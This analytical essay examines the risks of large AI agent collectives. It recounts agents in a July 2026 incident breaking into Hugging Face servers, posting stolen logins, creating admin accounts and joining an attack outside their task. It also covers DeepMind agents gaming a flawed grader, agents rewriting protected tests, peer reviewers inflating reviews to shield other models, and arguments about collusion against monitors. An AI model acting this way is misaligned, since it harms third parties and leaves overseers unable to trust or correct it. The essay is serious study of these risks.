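| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

In the news task, the newer model made single agents and teams more careful by the same amount, so teams stayed just as far behind. OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap between single agents and teams. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in teams, while GPT-5-mini had trouble sending the team's emails in the right format. The experiments therefore show that good behaviour does not carry over reliably from a single agent to a team, but not that teams are always worse.

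*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that researchers have used different notions of alignment, and that none of the studies it reviews establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. A team may therefore bring out a flaw that each member already had. For a company that tested one agent and found it safe, 500 of them misbehaving together is much the same problem whether or not the flaw was there from the start. But the remedy depends on the cause, because a flaw in the members calls for better training, while a flaw in how they divide their work calls for a different organisation. The results for Opus 4.5 suggest that training can help a great deal but may not be enough.

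Many groups never unite around a common aim. *Worse Together* (2026) found that agents working for different users can get in one another's way and produce worse results as a group. It cites *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues, for the claim that such conflicts could end in catastrophe. Such a group can do damage without any aim of its own, and its operators need a different remedy than they would for a collective whose members agree too much.

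### Why different aims lead to the same steps

Suppose the electricity company does not know what its collective is trying to achieve. The agents might want to keep outages off the record, buy as much reserve power as possible, or run the grid exactly as instructed. Any of these aims would be easier to achieve with access to more switches, more information about the grid and the company's plans, and some assurance that nobody will shut the agents down halfway. Getting these things is an intermediate aim, which a system pursues because it helps achieve something else.

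The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different goals would tend to share some of the same aims, and Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 under the name "instrumental convergence". Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that an agent is more likely to achieve its goal, whatever it is, if it has plenty of resources, keeps running and stops others from getting in its way. An agent that pursues its goal consistently enough will therefore tend to seek all three.

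The argument assumes an agent that plans ahead and has an aim it can't achieve quickly and with few resources, but the agent need not crave power or fear death. An agent that only has to fill in a form gains nothing from a second server. The incentive is stronger when the aim has no natural end, or when the agent can't be sure that it has succeeded. The July agents, for example, thought the scorer might still fail them, so they kept looking for more information and access. They broke into a computing environment that another company's customer had rented, because it gave them freer access to the internet.

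A group pursues these aims differently from a single agent, most clearly in how it gains access. Suppose each of 700 agents has a 0.5 per cent chance of finding a working password. Any one agent will almost certainly fail, but if their chances are independent, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. Once it posts the password, all 700 can use it. Instances of one model tend to search in the same places, so the real figure would be lower, but one success would still give all of them access. On 10 July, according to OpenAI, a single agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face login details in a public dataset and posted them for the others.

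The same arithmetic undermines restraint. If 699 agents leave a password alone and one uses it, the group has broken in.

A collective can also protect a project through members that do little to protect themselves. Some July agents gave up their own runs for an experiment, which an agent intent on preserving itself would be unlikely to do. But members took steps to keep the work going. The founder handed its notes to a successor, and others stored backups on the board so that they would survive a restart. Two agents each agreed to guard a modified program for the other.

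Controlled tests provide some support for the general thesis. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored 13 models on misaligned motives, dangerous capabilities and the ability to evade monitoring. The motives included power-seeking, which they define as an intermediate aim. They multiplied the three scores, because a system that lacks any one of these traits poses little risk, and compared the result with the models' behaviour in 400 simulated cases. A quarter of the cases involved several AI systems working together to get round restrictions.

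The combined score correlated at 0.84 with how often each model completed the harmful task undetected. Capability alone did not explain the differences, since Gemini 3 Pro failed more often than the similarly capable GPT-5.2. For individual scenarios the correlation was only 0.57, which leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained. Each scenario also had a particular motive built in, so the results are better evidence of how far models will pursue such an aim than of how they would acquire one.

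Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 earlier studies and judged the case for loss of control "weakly plausible", a phrase they use for the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the event. Most of the studies pointed towards danger, but they relied on artificial settings, and none reached a high standard for predicting real-world behaviour. The review covers systems only up to mid-2025, a year before the July attack. It also leaves out cases in which people hand over control voluntarily, so an electricity company can learn little from it about its own situation.

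### A short project or a lasting ambition?

The July agents shared a project tied to their test. The successor joined the attack on Hugging Face partly because it hoped the company's servers were connected to the exercises. It seems to have lost interest when other agents found no connection. After Hugging Face cancelled the stolen passwords, two of the remaining agents decided to wait, and a third posted that its password no longer worked. If the collective had held a lasting ambition to control Hugging Face, its members would probably have tried much harder to get back in.

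A lasting ambition would outlive the task that produced it. New members would take it up even if their own instructions gave them no reason to, and the group would return to it after an interruption. Some of what happened after 13 July is weak evidence of such an ambition. Agents went on attacking OpenAI's own systems, and newcomers started to use the board again. On 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that they had used for messages. But the company did not block the ExploitGym test until that day, so the later agents may just have run into the same obstacle as the earlier ones.

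From May to July, agents that got stuck tended to look for other agents and for more access, and each time they started a new project that served the tests in front of them. The evidence supports a lasting tendency that produces short-lived projects, and it doesn't require an ambition that spans them. This is only partly reassuring for a company whose collective runs the grid, because a project to beat a monthly score could continue for as long as the company keeps scoring, whereas a project that serves a test no longer has a purpose when the test ends after a few days.

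## Would the members stop a collective that goes wrong?

If the grid collective began to hide outages from its company, hundreds of its agents would have to cooperate. Any of them could refuse or tell an operator. Researchers were arguing about whether people can count on them to do so before anyone ran language models as agents, and much of the disagreement is about how alike the members are.

### The case for mutual checking

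Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks people can arrange many AI systems so that they check one another. He made the case in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and returns to it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. There he asks what would make collusion a losing strategy even for the most self-interested superintelligent AI. The systems he has in mind are "oracles", which answer questions and do not act by themselves. The argument has four steps:

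1. A plan to deceive people needs silence from every system they might ask about it, because one truthful answer can expose it.
2. The designers choose the conditions. They can train the systems separately, keep them from exchanging messages, give them no memory of earlier rounds and reward any system that finds a fault in another's answer.
3. Under those conditions, no system can be confident that the others will stay silent.
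4. A system that can't rely on the others does better by telling the truth.

Drexler concludes that people can readily prevent oracles from colluding, and can therefore use very capable AI on hard problems, including AI safety.

Suppose people ask twenty systems whether a design contains sabotage, and each system thinks every other has an independent 95 per cent chance of keeping quiet. The chance that all nineteen others do so is only 38 per cent. If speaking up brings a guaranteed reward, keeping quiet is worth the risk only if its reward would be more than two and a half times as large. But if the twenty are copies that expect to decide the same way, each can be sure that the others will keep quiet if it does, and the third step of the argument fails.

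Critics reply that systems much more intelligent than people would anticipate this dilemma. Each could work out how the others were likely to reason, and stay silent if it expected them to do the same. Even two systems with quite different aims might both prefer an even chance of controlling everything to the certainty of being switched off by people. Defenders of mutual checking answer that such a pact would be fragile, since either system would gain by breaking it once it became the stronger one. The critics' argument seems strongest for two very capable systems that can predict each other well, and weaker for a large, varied group that cannot communicate.

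The grid collective meets hardly any of the conditions in the second step. Its 500 agents run on one model, share a log, work together for months and gain nothing by exposing one another. Companies buy collectives for their teamwork, which depends on the messages and shared memory that Drexler's argument rules out. In July 2026, OpenAI tried to isolate its agents, but they found a way to write to one another.

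### The case for closing ranks

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expects some groups of copies to stick together. He wrote about emulations, programs that reproduce a human brain closely enough to do a person's job. This argument also has four steps:

1. Anyone who owns an emulation can copy it cheaply, and the copies start out with the same skills and values.
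2. Owners keep and multiply the copies that turn out to be most useful.
3. A copy that accepts its own deletion for the good of the group is more useful than one that fights to survive. It also gives up less than a person would, because other copies with the same aims carry on.
4. Groups of such copies outcompete the rest and become superorganisms, whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the whole.

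In a summary for the forum LessWrong, Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala attribute most of a superorganism's advantages to the first two steps, copying and keeping what works. Shulman argues that because such groups are capable and closely coordinated, they could be more likely to override human values, though they might also help solve global coordination problems. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he extended the argument to intelligent programs in general.

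In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson treated the paper as support for the view that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world. The paper matters even to people who reject that view, because a superorganism that ran only one region's power grid would still be dangerous.

The third step may be easier for AI agents than for emulations. An emulation of a person would presumably start with a person's fear of death, and owners would have to select against it over many rounds of copying. Within a day of finding one another, the July agents were volunteering for experiments that might end their runs, although many thought they had little to lose.

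The first step is less secure, because copies with different instructions can work against one another, as they did in Anthropic's sabotage experiment. Members' readiness to sacrifice themselves can also hurt the group, since a member that cares more about its host than about the collective might give up its own run to expose the others.

Drexler and Shulman describe different groups, so both could be right. AIs that were trained separately and have no contact have little reason to trust one another, while copies with a shared aim have strong reason to. To judge a particular collective, we need to know how independently its members decide.

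### How likely is an objection?

Suppose each of 100 members has a 5 per cent chance of objecting to a harmful plan. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody objects is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 per cent, so the chance that at least one objects is 99.4 per cent. If they all make the same decision, that chance is only 5 per cent.

Most collectives will fall somewhere between these extremes. To see how quickly the odds change, suppose the 100 members are divided into equal blocks. Members of the same block always decide alike, and the blocks decide independently.

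| Number of blocks | Chance that at least one member objects |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 per cent |
| 2 | 9.8 per cent |
| 5 | 22.6 per cent |
| 10 | 40.1 per cent |
| 20 | 64.2 per cent |
| 50 | 92.3 per cent |
| 100 | 99.4 per cent |

If the instances of each model decide alike, a company that replaces half its agents with a rival's model moves at best from the first row of the table to the second. It would need fourteen blocks for an objection to be more likely than not.

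The average number of objectors is five in every row. In a single block, all 100 members object one time in twenty, and nobody objects the rest of the time. The advantage of uniform members is that if they do object, nobody is left to carry out the plan. Independent members almost guarantee a warning, but it will typically come from about five agents, whom the other 95 can ignore.

The calculation also assumes that every member can see the plan. Will Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, mentions a hacking group that split a campaign among subagents to get past their safeguards. Members that receive only harmless-looking pieces have almost no chance of objecting, however independent they are. Anderson also warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that misalignment picked up from the context of a task may be correlated across instances. If a misleading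 entry in the grid's log can sway one agent, it can probably sway the others that read it.

An objection must then reach someone who can act on it. If each objection has a separate one-in-ten chance of doing so, the probability that at least one gets through falls from 99.4 to 39 per cent, even with fully independent members. If all objections go to the same mailbox, and there is a one-in-ten chance that anyone reads it in time, the probability is just under 10 per cent, and having more objectors does not help when nobody reads it.

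### A hundred agents and a flawed grader

Google DeepMind came across this problem while studying how agents collaborate on mathematics. Its paper, *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, appeared on 3 September 2026, according to The Indian Express. The researchers asked 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. The agents had a public board, private messages and a shared library of every proof the automatic grader accepted. The researchers prohibited cheating and warned the agents that any attempt would earn no credit.

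The agents started at 11:18 and had solved 37 problems by 12:15. Then an agent named prover-theta found a flaw in the grader that let it pass off unproved statements as proved. Other agents found its false proofs in the library and copied the method. Within 27 minutes they had "solved" the remaining 34 problems, one every 48 seconds on average. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* gives the breakdown:

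| What the agents did | Share of the 100 agents |
|---|---|
| Cheated without hesitation | 9 per cent |
| Refused at first, then cheated | 5 per cent |
| Opposed the cheating | 24 per cent |
| Never noticed it | 62 per cent |

Of the 38 agents that knew about the cheat, 24 opposed it. One of them, prover-beta, checked the library, told three peers that the proofs were fraudulent and wrote in its research journal that it would prove nothing more until integrity returned. Another, prover-rho, confirmed that the flaw worked but declined to use it. It then warned the others on the public board, filed a bug report and quit. These agents gave up their chances of credit to protest, so agents in a group of copies do not always make sacrifices in support of the group's wrongdoing.

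The objectors still failed to stop it. Each problem closed to the other agents once one agent's proof was accepted, and a false proof took far less work than a real one. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, stresses that the objectors had no means of enforcement. They could not dispute a claim, remove a false proof from the library or penalise the agent that had posted it. They could complain to the organisers through a feedback channel, but nobody was monitoring it, and the researchers read the complaints only after the run.

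Agents can also stop objecting when no one responds. Five agents at first refused to cheat but later joined in. One reasoned that the warning in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff", since others had cheated without consequence. Others had seen cheating agents claim problems that they themselves were working on honestly. An agent's chance of objecting can therefore fall over time, unlike the fixed 5 per cent in the calculation, and a host that responds slowly may lose some of its original objectors.

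All 100 agents ran on the same model, yet they split into opposing camps, so assuming that they would all act alike would have been far too pessimistic in this case. Each agent had its own mathematical persona and working environment, and they came across the cheat at different times. These differences may explain much of the split. If an electricity company gave 300 monitoring agents the same role and the same log, their behavior would probably vary less.

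The objectors may also have behaved better because they suspected a test. One of them, prover-phi, guessed that the researchers had planted the problems to see whether agents would cheat. The guess was wrong, but an agent that believes its developers are watching has an extra reason to protest. According to The Next Web, the cheating and the opposition to it recurred in independent runs, so they were probably not a fluke, but the agents in those runs may also have suspected a test.

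### Refusals in July 2026

OpenAI's agents objected much less often, and almost none of their objections reached anyone outside the group. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that recognised another's activity on Hugging Face as malicious and decided to stay away from it. A second agent had a key that could reboot or delete some of Hugging Face's machines. It did neither, on ethical grounds, but continued with the rest of the attack. Many others saw that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

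In the clearest case of a successful objection, an agent had found login details for an email account and thought of writing to the owner of a restricted dataset to ask for access. Unsure whether this was acceptable, it asked the board to approve or veto the idea. Another agent vetoed it, saying the email would amount to social engineering, which means manipulating a person into giving access. The first agent dropped the idea.

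The veto worked because the proposing agent had asked first, waited for an answer and accepted it. The veto had no effect on the break-in. The objector was posting as 38148c, the name of the agent that had found the way into Hugging Face's servers. A member's objection to one step is therefore weak evidence that it will object to the next.

Wijk and colleagues also searched all of their roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a human. They found between three and six, none of which did so. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it and did not look for one. Some treated the board as the proper authority. One agent that saw a private key in the logs appealed to the board for urgent containment, so its warning went to the same group that was carrying out the attack. The investigators did not count refusals in a comparable way,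 and there may have been more than the few they describe.

Several differences might explain why so many more of DeepMind's agents objected. The models were different, and OpenAI had trained its own to be highly persistent. Most of the July agents also had tasks they could not complete honestly. The incentives differed too. DeepMind's agents competed for a limited number of problems, so every cheat took something from an honest agent. The July agents each had their own exercise, and a trick that worked for one might help them all. Nobody has tested how much the incentives mattered, but the results fit Drexler's argument that members check one another more reliably when they gain by it. Agents on the grid that share one monthly score would have the same incentives as the July agents.

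### From refusing to reporting

Small experiments in Zhang's *The Troy Moment* (2026) suggest that agents can resist a bad example and still fail to report it. Zhang gave agents seven software repairs to make, each with a test that no correct repair could pass, and told them not to change the tests. In 104 runs across three models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, the agents learned that a peer had changed a test and whether the peer had been punished. None of them followed the peer's example. When a forged message claimed that someone in authority had allowed the change, agents made it in three of 52 runs.

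GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the July attack, so that model's resistance to a bad example has limits. Zhang's agents heard about a single peer, whereas the July agents joined hundreds that offered them tools and help. The forged messages suggest that collectives with a controller have a weakness, because members that ignore a misbehaving peer may still obey an instruction that seems to come from the controller.

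Claude Fable 5.1 never changed a protected test, but how often it referred the problem to a human depended on the wording of the task. It did so in all 53 runs with detailed instructions that marked the tests as off limits. With a shorter instruction to stop if it found a flawed test, it referred the problem to a human in only 6 of 28 runs. An agent that stops without reporting the problem has followed the rules, but its operator learns nothing about the conflict or what the other agents are doing.

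Zhang also put agents in teams of three with a shared message board. The agents usually checked one another's claims before acting on them. In teams that mixed all three models, different agents diagnosed the problem, set rules and referred it to a human. This is modest support for combining different models, because the collectives in question are far larger.

Checking may be unreliable even when it is an agent's official job. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports a study of seven leading models by researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz. The study suggests that an agent assigned to assess another may inflate the review if it thinks a bad one could get the other agent shut down. On the grid, the 20 agents that check the work of the rest might report routine errors but understate faults that would lead the company to shut the collective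 down.

### How insects police their workers

Shulman compared software superorganisms to social insects, some of which police their own members. Honeybee workers don't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. In what biologists call worker policing, other workers eat most of these eggs but leave the queen's eggs alone.

Family ties help to explain why honeybee workers destroy one another's eggs. Biologists measure how closely two animals are related by the genes they share through common ancestors. A worker's relatedness to a son of the queen is 0.25. Her average relatedness to another worker's son is 1/8 + 1/(4*n*), where *n* is the number of males that fathered the queen's daughters in equal shares. With one father, this is 0.375, so a worker's genes spread more if her sisters breed. With ten fathers it is only 0.15, and her genes spread more if she destroys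 her sisters' eggs. Honeybee queens usually mate with ten or more males, so on this account the workers police one another because they are not too closely related.

Unlike DeepMind's objectors, the bees can also intervene directly. A worker that finds another worker's egg can eat it on the spot, without persuading the colony or waiting for the queen.

The comparison with bees is limited because evolution has shaped them to police one another, while agents that share weights have no genes to pass on and no inherited interest in one another's success or failure. Bees can also tell a worker's egg from a queen's, largely by scent, but a switching command that serves a hidden aim may look just like an ordinary one.

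Policing among bees also serves the colony, and a beekeeper benefits only where the colony's interests match his own. In an AI collective, a member that reports the others to the host may look to them like the one breaking the rules. The July agents already pressured a member that hesitated to risk its run for the group. A collective that enforced its own aims as reliably as bees remove eggs might be very orderly, but it would first silence the members most likely to warn its host.

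## When do the interests of a collective and its host part?

The members of a collective may not object when it goes wrong, so its host is safest if the collective can do well only when the host does. The interests of the collective and its host can diverge long before anything looks like a revolt. Economists have studied for decades how this happens between people.

### A delegate that knows more than its employer

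A car owner takes a noisy car to a mechanic, who can tell whether the brakes need replacing and earns more if they do. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which a principal (the owner) hands a task to an agent (the mechanic) who knows more about it and wants something slightly different. The agent need not be software. An agency rent is whatever the mechanic gains from knowing more than the owner.

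The grid company is in the owner's position. On a hot day, its 60 buying agents might ask for 700 megawatts of reserve power even though their data show that 600 are enough, because an outage would hurt the collective's monthly score more than the extra cost would. The company then pays for 100 megawatts it doesn't need, and the same collective produces the forecasts that would reveal this.

The company can check some requests and penalise exaggeration. Suppose the collective gains *G* by exaggerating, the company checks with probability *p*, and the collective loses *F* if caught. The collective then does better by being honest only if *pF* is greater than *G*. If the company checks one request in ten, the penalty has to be more than ten times the gain. Unlike a manager, a collective has no bonus to lose, so the company's main penalty is to cut its authority or replace it. That threat works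 only if the company could cope with the consequences of carrying it out.

Competition is another standard remedy. The car owner can ask three garages for a price and choose the cheapest. But two collectives that run on the same model may exaggerate in the same way, so the company would learn little if they agreed.

Economic theory offers little guidance on how much a principal could lose by delegating to an AI. Most models assume that the principal knows every action the delegate could take but can't see which one it took. But a company can't write a rule against its agents trading favours with a supplier's agents if it has never imagined that they might. Few models consider a delegate that reasons better than its principal.

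### What changes when the delegate can grow

A collective could use its gains to grow, for example by running more agents on spare computing time, whereas a mechanic who overcharges usually spends the money elsewhere. If the collective grew by 2 per cent a month, it would double in size in three years, though no single month's growth would look alarming. The company may well approve each step, because a collective that performs well is the obvious choice for the next task.

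As the collective grows, its incentive to be honest weakens. More agents make more decisions, so the same staff check a smaller share of them and *p* falls. A larger collective is harder to replace, so the threat of replacement becomes less credible and *F* falls too. *G* rises with the budget the collective handles. The agency rent can therefore grow from small to large even if the collective's aims stay the same.

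Human departments also seek more staff, money and power for their own benefit, but they have to recruit people who have lives outside work and can complain or resign. An AI collective can add members that all start with the same tendencies.

The collective's growth doesn't have to hurt its host, though. If the collective can grow only when the company does, it has a reason to look after the company. If it can grow somewhere else, that reason is weaker. Biologists have studied a similar question about parasites.

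### Hosts and their passengers

A parasite can spread vertically, from parent to offspring, or horizontally, between hosts that are not parent and offspring. A parasite that spreads only vertically dies out if its hosts don't reproduce, so natural selection should favour milder strains. One that spreads horizontally can make its host very ill and still succeed, provided it reaches the next host in time. Biologists call this prediction the continuum hypothesis. García-Ordóñez and Pagán (2024) point out in *Vertical and horizontal transmission of plant viruses* that most of the work behind it has been theoretical.

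Pagán, Montes and colleagues (2014), in *Vertical Transmission Selects for Reduced Virulence in a Plant Virus*, tested this with cucumber mosaic virus in thale cress, a small plant common in laboratories. They put three strains of the virus through five rounds of infection. Some lines of virus spread only through seeds, some only from plant to plant, and some alternated between the two. The researchers then infected plants from the original seed stock with these lines and measured how much the infection reduced their seed production.

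| Virus strain | Seed loss at the start | After passing through seeds | After passing between plants | After alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fny | 75% | 58% | 74% | 56% |
| LS | 76% | 60% | 78% | 62% |
| De72 | 68% | 60% | 70% | 61% |

Viruses that had to pass through seeds became milder, although the change in De72 was too small to be statistically reliable. Viruses that passed only between plants did about as much harm as before. The plants had changed too. In the descendants of plants that had carried the virus for five generations, seed loss was only 28 to 35 per cent, which Pagán and colleagues attribute partly to the plants adapting. But these descendants had become less resistant to the original viruses.

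A collective that can run only on its host's machines, and grows only as the host grows, resembles a seed-borne virus, while one that can also run on rented servers or at other companies resembles a virus that moves between plants. If the comparison holds, a collective tied to one host will tend to treat that host better, because it would lose more if the host went bankrupt. However, even the milder viruses reduced the original plants' seed production by more than half. A tied collective also needs only that its host survive, and it would lose out if the host were free to leave.

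According to *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, a review of the theory and its tests, almost all parasites that spread vertically can also spread horizontally, and theory predicts that mixing the two routes still favours milder strains. The viruses that alternated between routes fit this prediction. A collective that sometimes runs elsewhere may therefore behave quite differently from one that always moves on.

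The prediction becomes less certain when hosts fight back. Shillcock, Úbeda and Wild (2023), in *Vertical transmission does not always lead to benign pathogen–host associations*, model infection as a game. The pathogen's trait is the extra death rate it causes, *α*, and the host's trait is its rate of recovery, *γ*. Their equations imply that the pathogen does best when

*α* = *n*/(1 − *n*) × (*μ* + *γ* − *vb*)

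Here *μ* is the host's ordinary death rate, *b* is the birth rate of infected hosts, and *v* is the probability that a newborn catches the infection from its parent. The number *n*, between 0 and 1, measures how much faster a pathogen spreads between hosts if it does more harm.

With *n* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.1, *γ* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.3, the level of harm that is best for the pathogen, *α*, falls from 0.6 without vertical transmission to 0.3 when every newborn catches the infection. But if hosts respond by recovering faster, raising *γ* to 0.9, the best *α* rises to 0.7 (leaving aside any effect on births), because a pathogen loses little by harming a host that will soon clear it. In this model, infection of every newborn could lead either to both sides becoming mild or to a stable balance that was more harmful than the one without vertical transmission. By analogy, a company that constantly threatens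 to replace its collective may give it a reason to take what it can quickly.

The comparison with parasites fails in several ways. Natural selection works on many strains over generations, while a company may have a single collective that has never competed with another. A capable collective can also predict what it would lose if its host failed. Most importantly, a virus harms the plant as it multiplies, while copying software to a new host need not damage the old one. A supplier that wants to sell its collective to more companies has to keep its current customers happy, so good service can even help the collective spread. But customers can reward only the service they can judge, and like the car owner, they know less than the delegate.

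### When it pays to keep a harmful collective

A parasite has gone too far when its host dies, but a collective reaches its limit earlier, when the host decides to replace it. An invented calculation shows where that limit lies. Let *V* be the collective's value to the host and *A* the value of the best alternative, such as human operators or a rival's collective. Switching costs *C*, and the host loses *D* because the collective serves itself. Keeping the collective is worth *V* − *D*, and replacing it is worth *A* − *C*. The host therefore keeps it as long as

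*D* ≤ *V* − *A* + *C*

Suppose the grid company's staff gradually lose their skills and its other systems come to rely on the collective.

| | When the collective arrives | Some years later |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the collective (*V*) | 100 | 100 |
| Value of the best alternative (*A*) | 70 | 40 |
| Cost of switching (*C*) | 10 | 50 |
| Largest loss the company will accept | 40 | 110 |

The later limit of 110 is more than the collective delivers. If the collective took all 110, the company would be 10 worse off than if it got nothing and paid nothing, but it would still have no reason to switch, because switching would leave it equally worse off. The collective doesn't have to plan any of this. The limit rose by 70, with 30 coming from a worse alternative and 40 from a higher switching cost, and both can result from ordinary use.

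These figures cover a single year. If the company pays the switching cost once and benefits for *T* years, the limit per year is *V* − *A* + *C*/*T*. Over ten years, the limit rises only from 31 to 65, and nearly all of the rise comes from the fall in *A*. A patient company is much harder to exploit, but patience doesn't help it if the alternative has become worse. The rule also assumes that the company can measure its losses. If only half of the loss shows up in its accounts, it will tolerate twice as much.

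A collective that takes as much as it can without being replaced leaves the company with *A* − *C*, whatever the value of *V*. In the single-year example, that is 60 at the start and −10 later. Improving such a collective would not help the company, because the collective would keep the whole gain.

The biological model of Shillcock and colleagues usually gives the opposite result. When clearing an infection takes more of a host's resources, the host recovers more slowly, and the pathogen then does better by being mild. The results differ because a pathogen shortens its own stay by killing its host, whereas a collective can take a great deal from a company that stays in business. A collective that couldn't run anywhere else would also have a reason to hold back if it was taking so much that the company might go bankrupt.

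A company that foresees this can pay to keep *A* high, for example by training operators or giving some of the work to a rival system. If the company were certain that the collective would take as much as it could, avoiding the later position would be worth up to 70 a year. If the company put the chance at one in ten and expected no loss otherwise, it should be willing to pay up to 7 a year.

This is a good reply, because it shows that dependence is partly a choice. But the company has to start paying for a team of spare operators while the collective is serving it well and the team looks like waste. A manager who expects to leave in three years can save the money and pass the risk to a successor. Rivals that don't pay will have lower costs, so the competition that pushes companies to delegate also discourages them from keeping spare operators. The company may even ask the collective to review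 its budget, and the collective could recommend cutting the team based on figures that are accurate for a normal year.

### Skills that nobody practises

The value of the alternative depends heavily on whether people can still do the work. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It gives the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but can't cook and goes hungry. Similarly, the grid company could own every switch and still be unable to supply electricity without the collective.

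Chin and colleagues say that any system needs to sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. Long reliance on a collective could weaken these abilities unevenly. Operators who have watched a screen for years may still be able to open a switch by hand, but have trouble deciding which one to open when several alarms go off at once. They also stress that people can lose control without an AI gaining it. If the collective broke down and nobody could replace it, neither the company nor the collective would control the grid.

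Skills may start to decline even before AI takes over a task. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls this anticipatory disinvestment. When people expect AI to do a job soon, students have less reason to learn it and companies have less reason to train them. The resulting shortage of skilled people makes AI more necessary. This argument is based on incentives, not on measurements of lost skill.

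A workforce can lose a skill because its members forget it or because new members never learn it. Suppose the grid company has 40 operators who can run the network by hand, a tenth of them leave each year, and nobody trains replacements. After ten years only 14 are left, even if none of them has forgotten anything. A test of how well the remaining operators work without AI would miss this loss. It would detect forgetting, though, and forgetting could make the company's ability to run the network by hand decline faster than the number of trained operators.

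AI could also slow the decline, since a collective can run simulations in which operators practise rare emergencies they would otherwise never see. So the fall in *A* from 70 to 40 is an assumption, and a company that wanted an estimate would have to test its own staff. The incentive to stop training is easier to establish than how fast a workforce would lose its skills.

### Losing influence without a plot

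In the switching model, the host loses because one collective serves itself. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, argues that people could lose control to AI even if no single system or person is to blame.

His main story, the "Production Web", begins with software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. Companies that use it to automate management outcompete the others, which then have to automate too. The most automated companies increasingly trade with one another and need little from anyone else. Regulators can't keep track of what they do, and it is hard to show in court that they do harm because they sell people plenty of cheap goods. By the time people realise that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies eventually use up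 resources that people need to live.

Critch then changes who does what, but the ending stays the same. In one version, companies automate engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports. Countries with looser rules then attract the new companies, and the others relax their rules or fall behind. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, which means it tends to continue whoever carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. It makes little difference who walks in front, and if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up.

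In Critch's story, competition keeps the process on course because it rewards companies that produce faster and eliminates those that don't. Correcting or shutting down one system may not be enough, because another can take its place. Critch recommends reducing competitive pressure as well as making individual systems safer. In one version of the story, governments could stop the companies only by fighting a civil war against them and the people who depend on them. In the switching model, this means *C* has become so large that almost any loss is tolerable by comparison.

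One reviewer who admires the essay objects that it assumes companies always adopt the most efficient method, when large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may resist. Another reviewer thinks the biggest dangers do come from agents with bad aims, and that the essay distracts from them.

Other critics ask why the owners would lose out if each company's AI were loyal to them. A loyal AI would warn the board that the company was heading for disaster, and loyal advisers would give governments the same warning. Governments already regulate companies over much smaller harms. These critics also doubt that ruthless companies would win quickly. Suppose most companies reinvest 99 per cent of their income, while one reinvests 95 per cent and spends the rest on people. If they all earn the same return, the generous company's share of the total would shrink by only about a third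 while the economy grew 10,000-fold.

Defenders reply that each board might tell its AI to stop checking in because the checks slow the company down. The AI would be following instructions, yet its decisions would gradually diverge from what the board wanted. Every board might prefer that they all slow down, but any board that did so alone would be at a disadvantage.

The critics' point about loyalty is strong. In the story, the companies' real objectives are opaque and came from training that rewarded productive business, so the systems were misaligned in the ordinary sense as well. *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, published shortly afterwards, is similar in many ways but imagines what might happen if alignment is hard. Misalignment explains why the systems do harm, and competition explains why people give them so much freedom and take so long to withdraw it.

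Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower loss of influence across whole societies. People steer economies and governments deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also have influence because these institutions need their work. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. If AI did most of the work, companies would have less reason to keep workers content, and a government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. As principals, citizens would lose their main penalty, because a strike would have little effect if their work wasn't needed.

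People might at first grow richer while their share of economic power shrank, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that people who lost influence in one area would find it harder to keep it in others. For instance, a state might try to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from AI could use their wealth to influence the state and public opinion.

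Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that such scenarios leave out social conflict. In them, he argues, feedback loops only make the danger worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. But people interpret events and act on them, sometimes before they happen. Customers who believe their bank will fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money, even if it was sound. Similarly, fear of advanced AI could provoke upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", well before the technology arrives.

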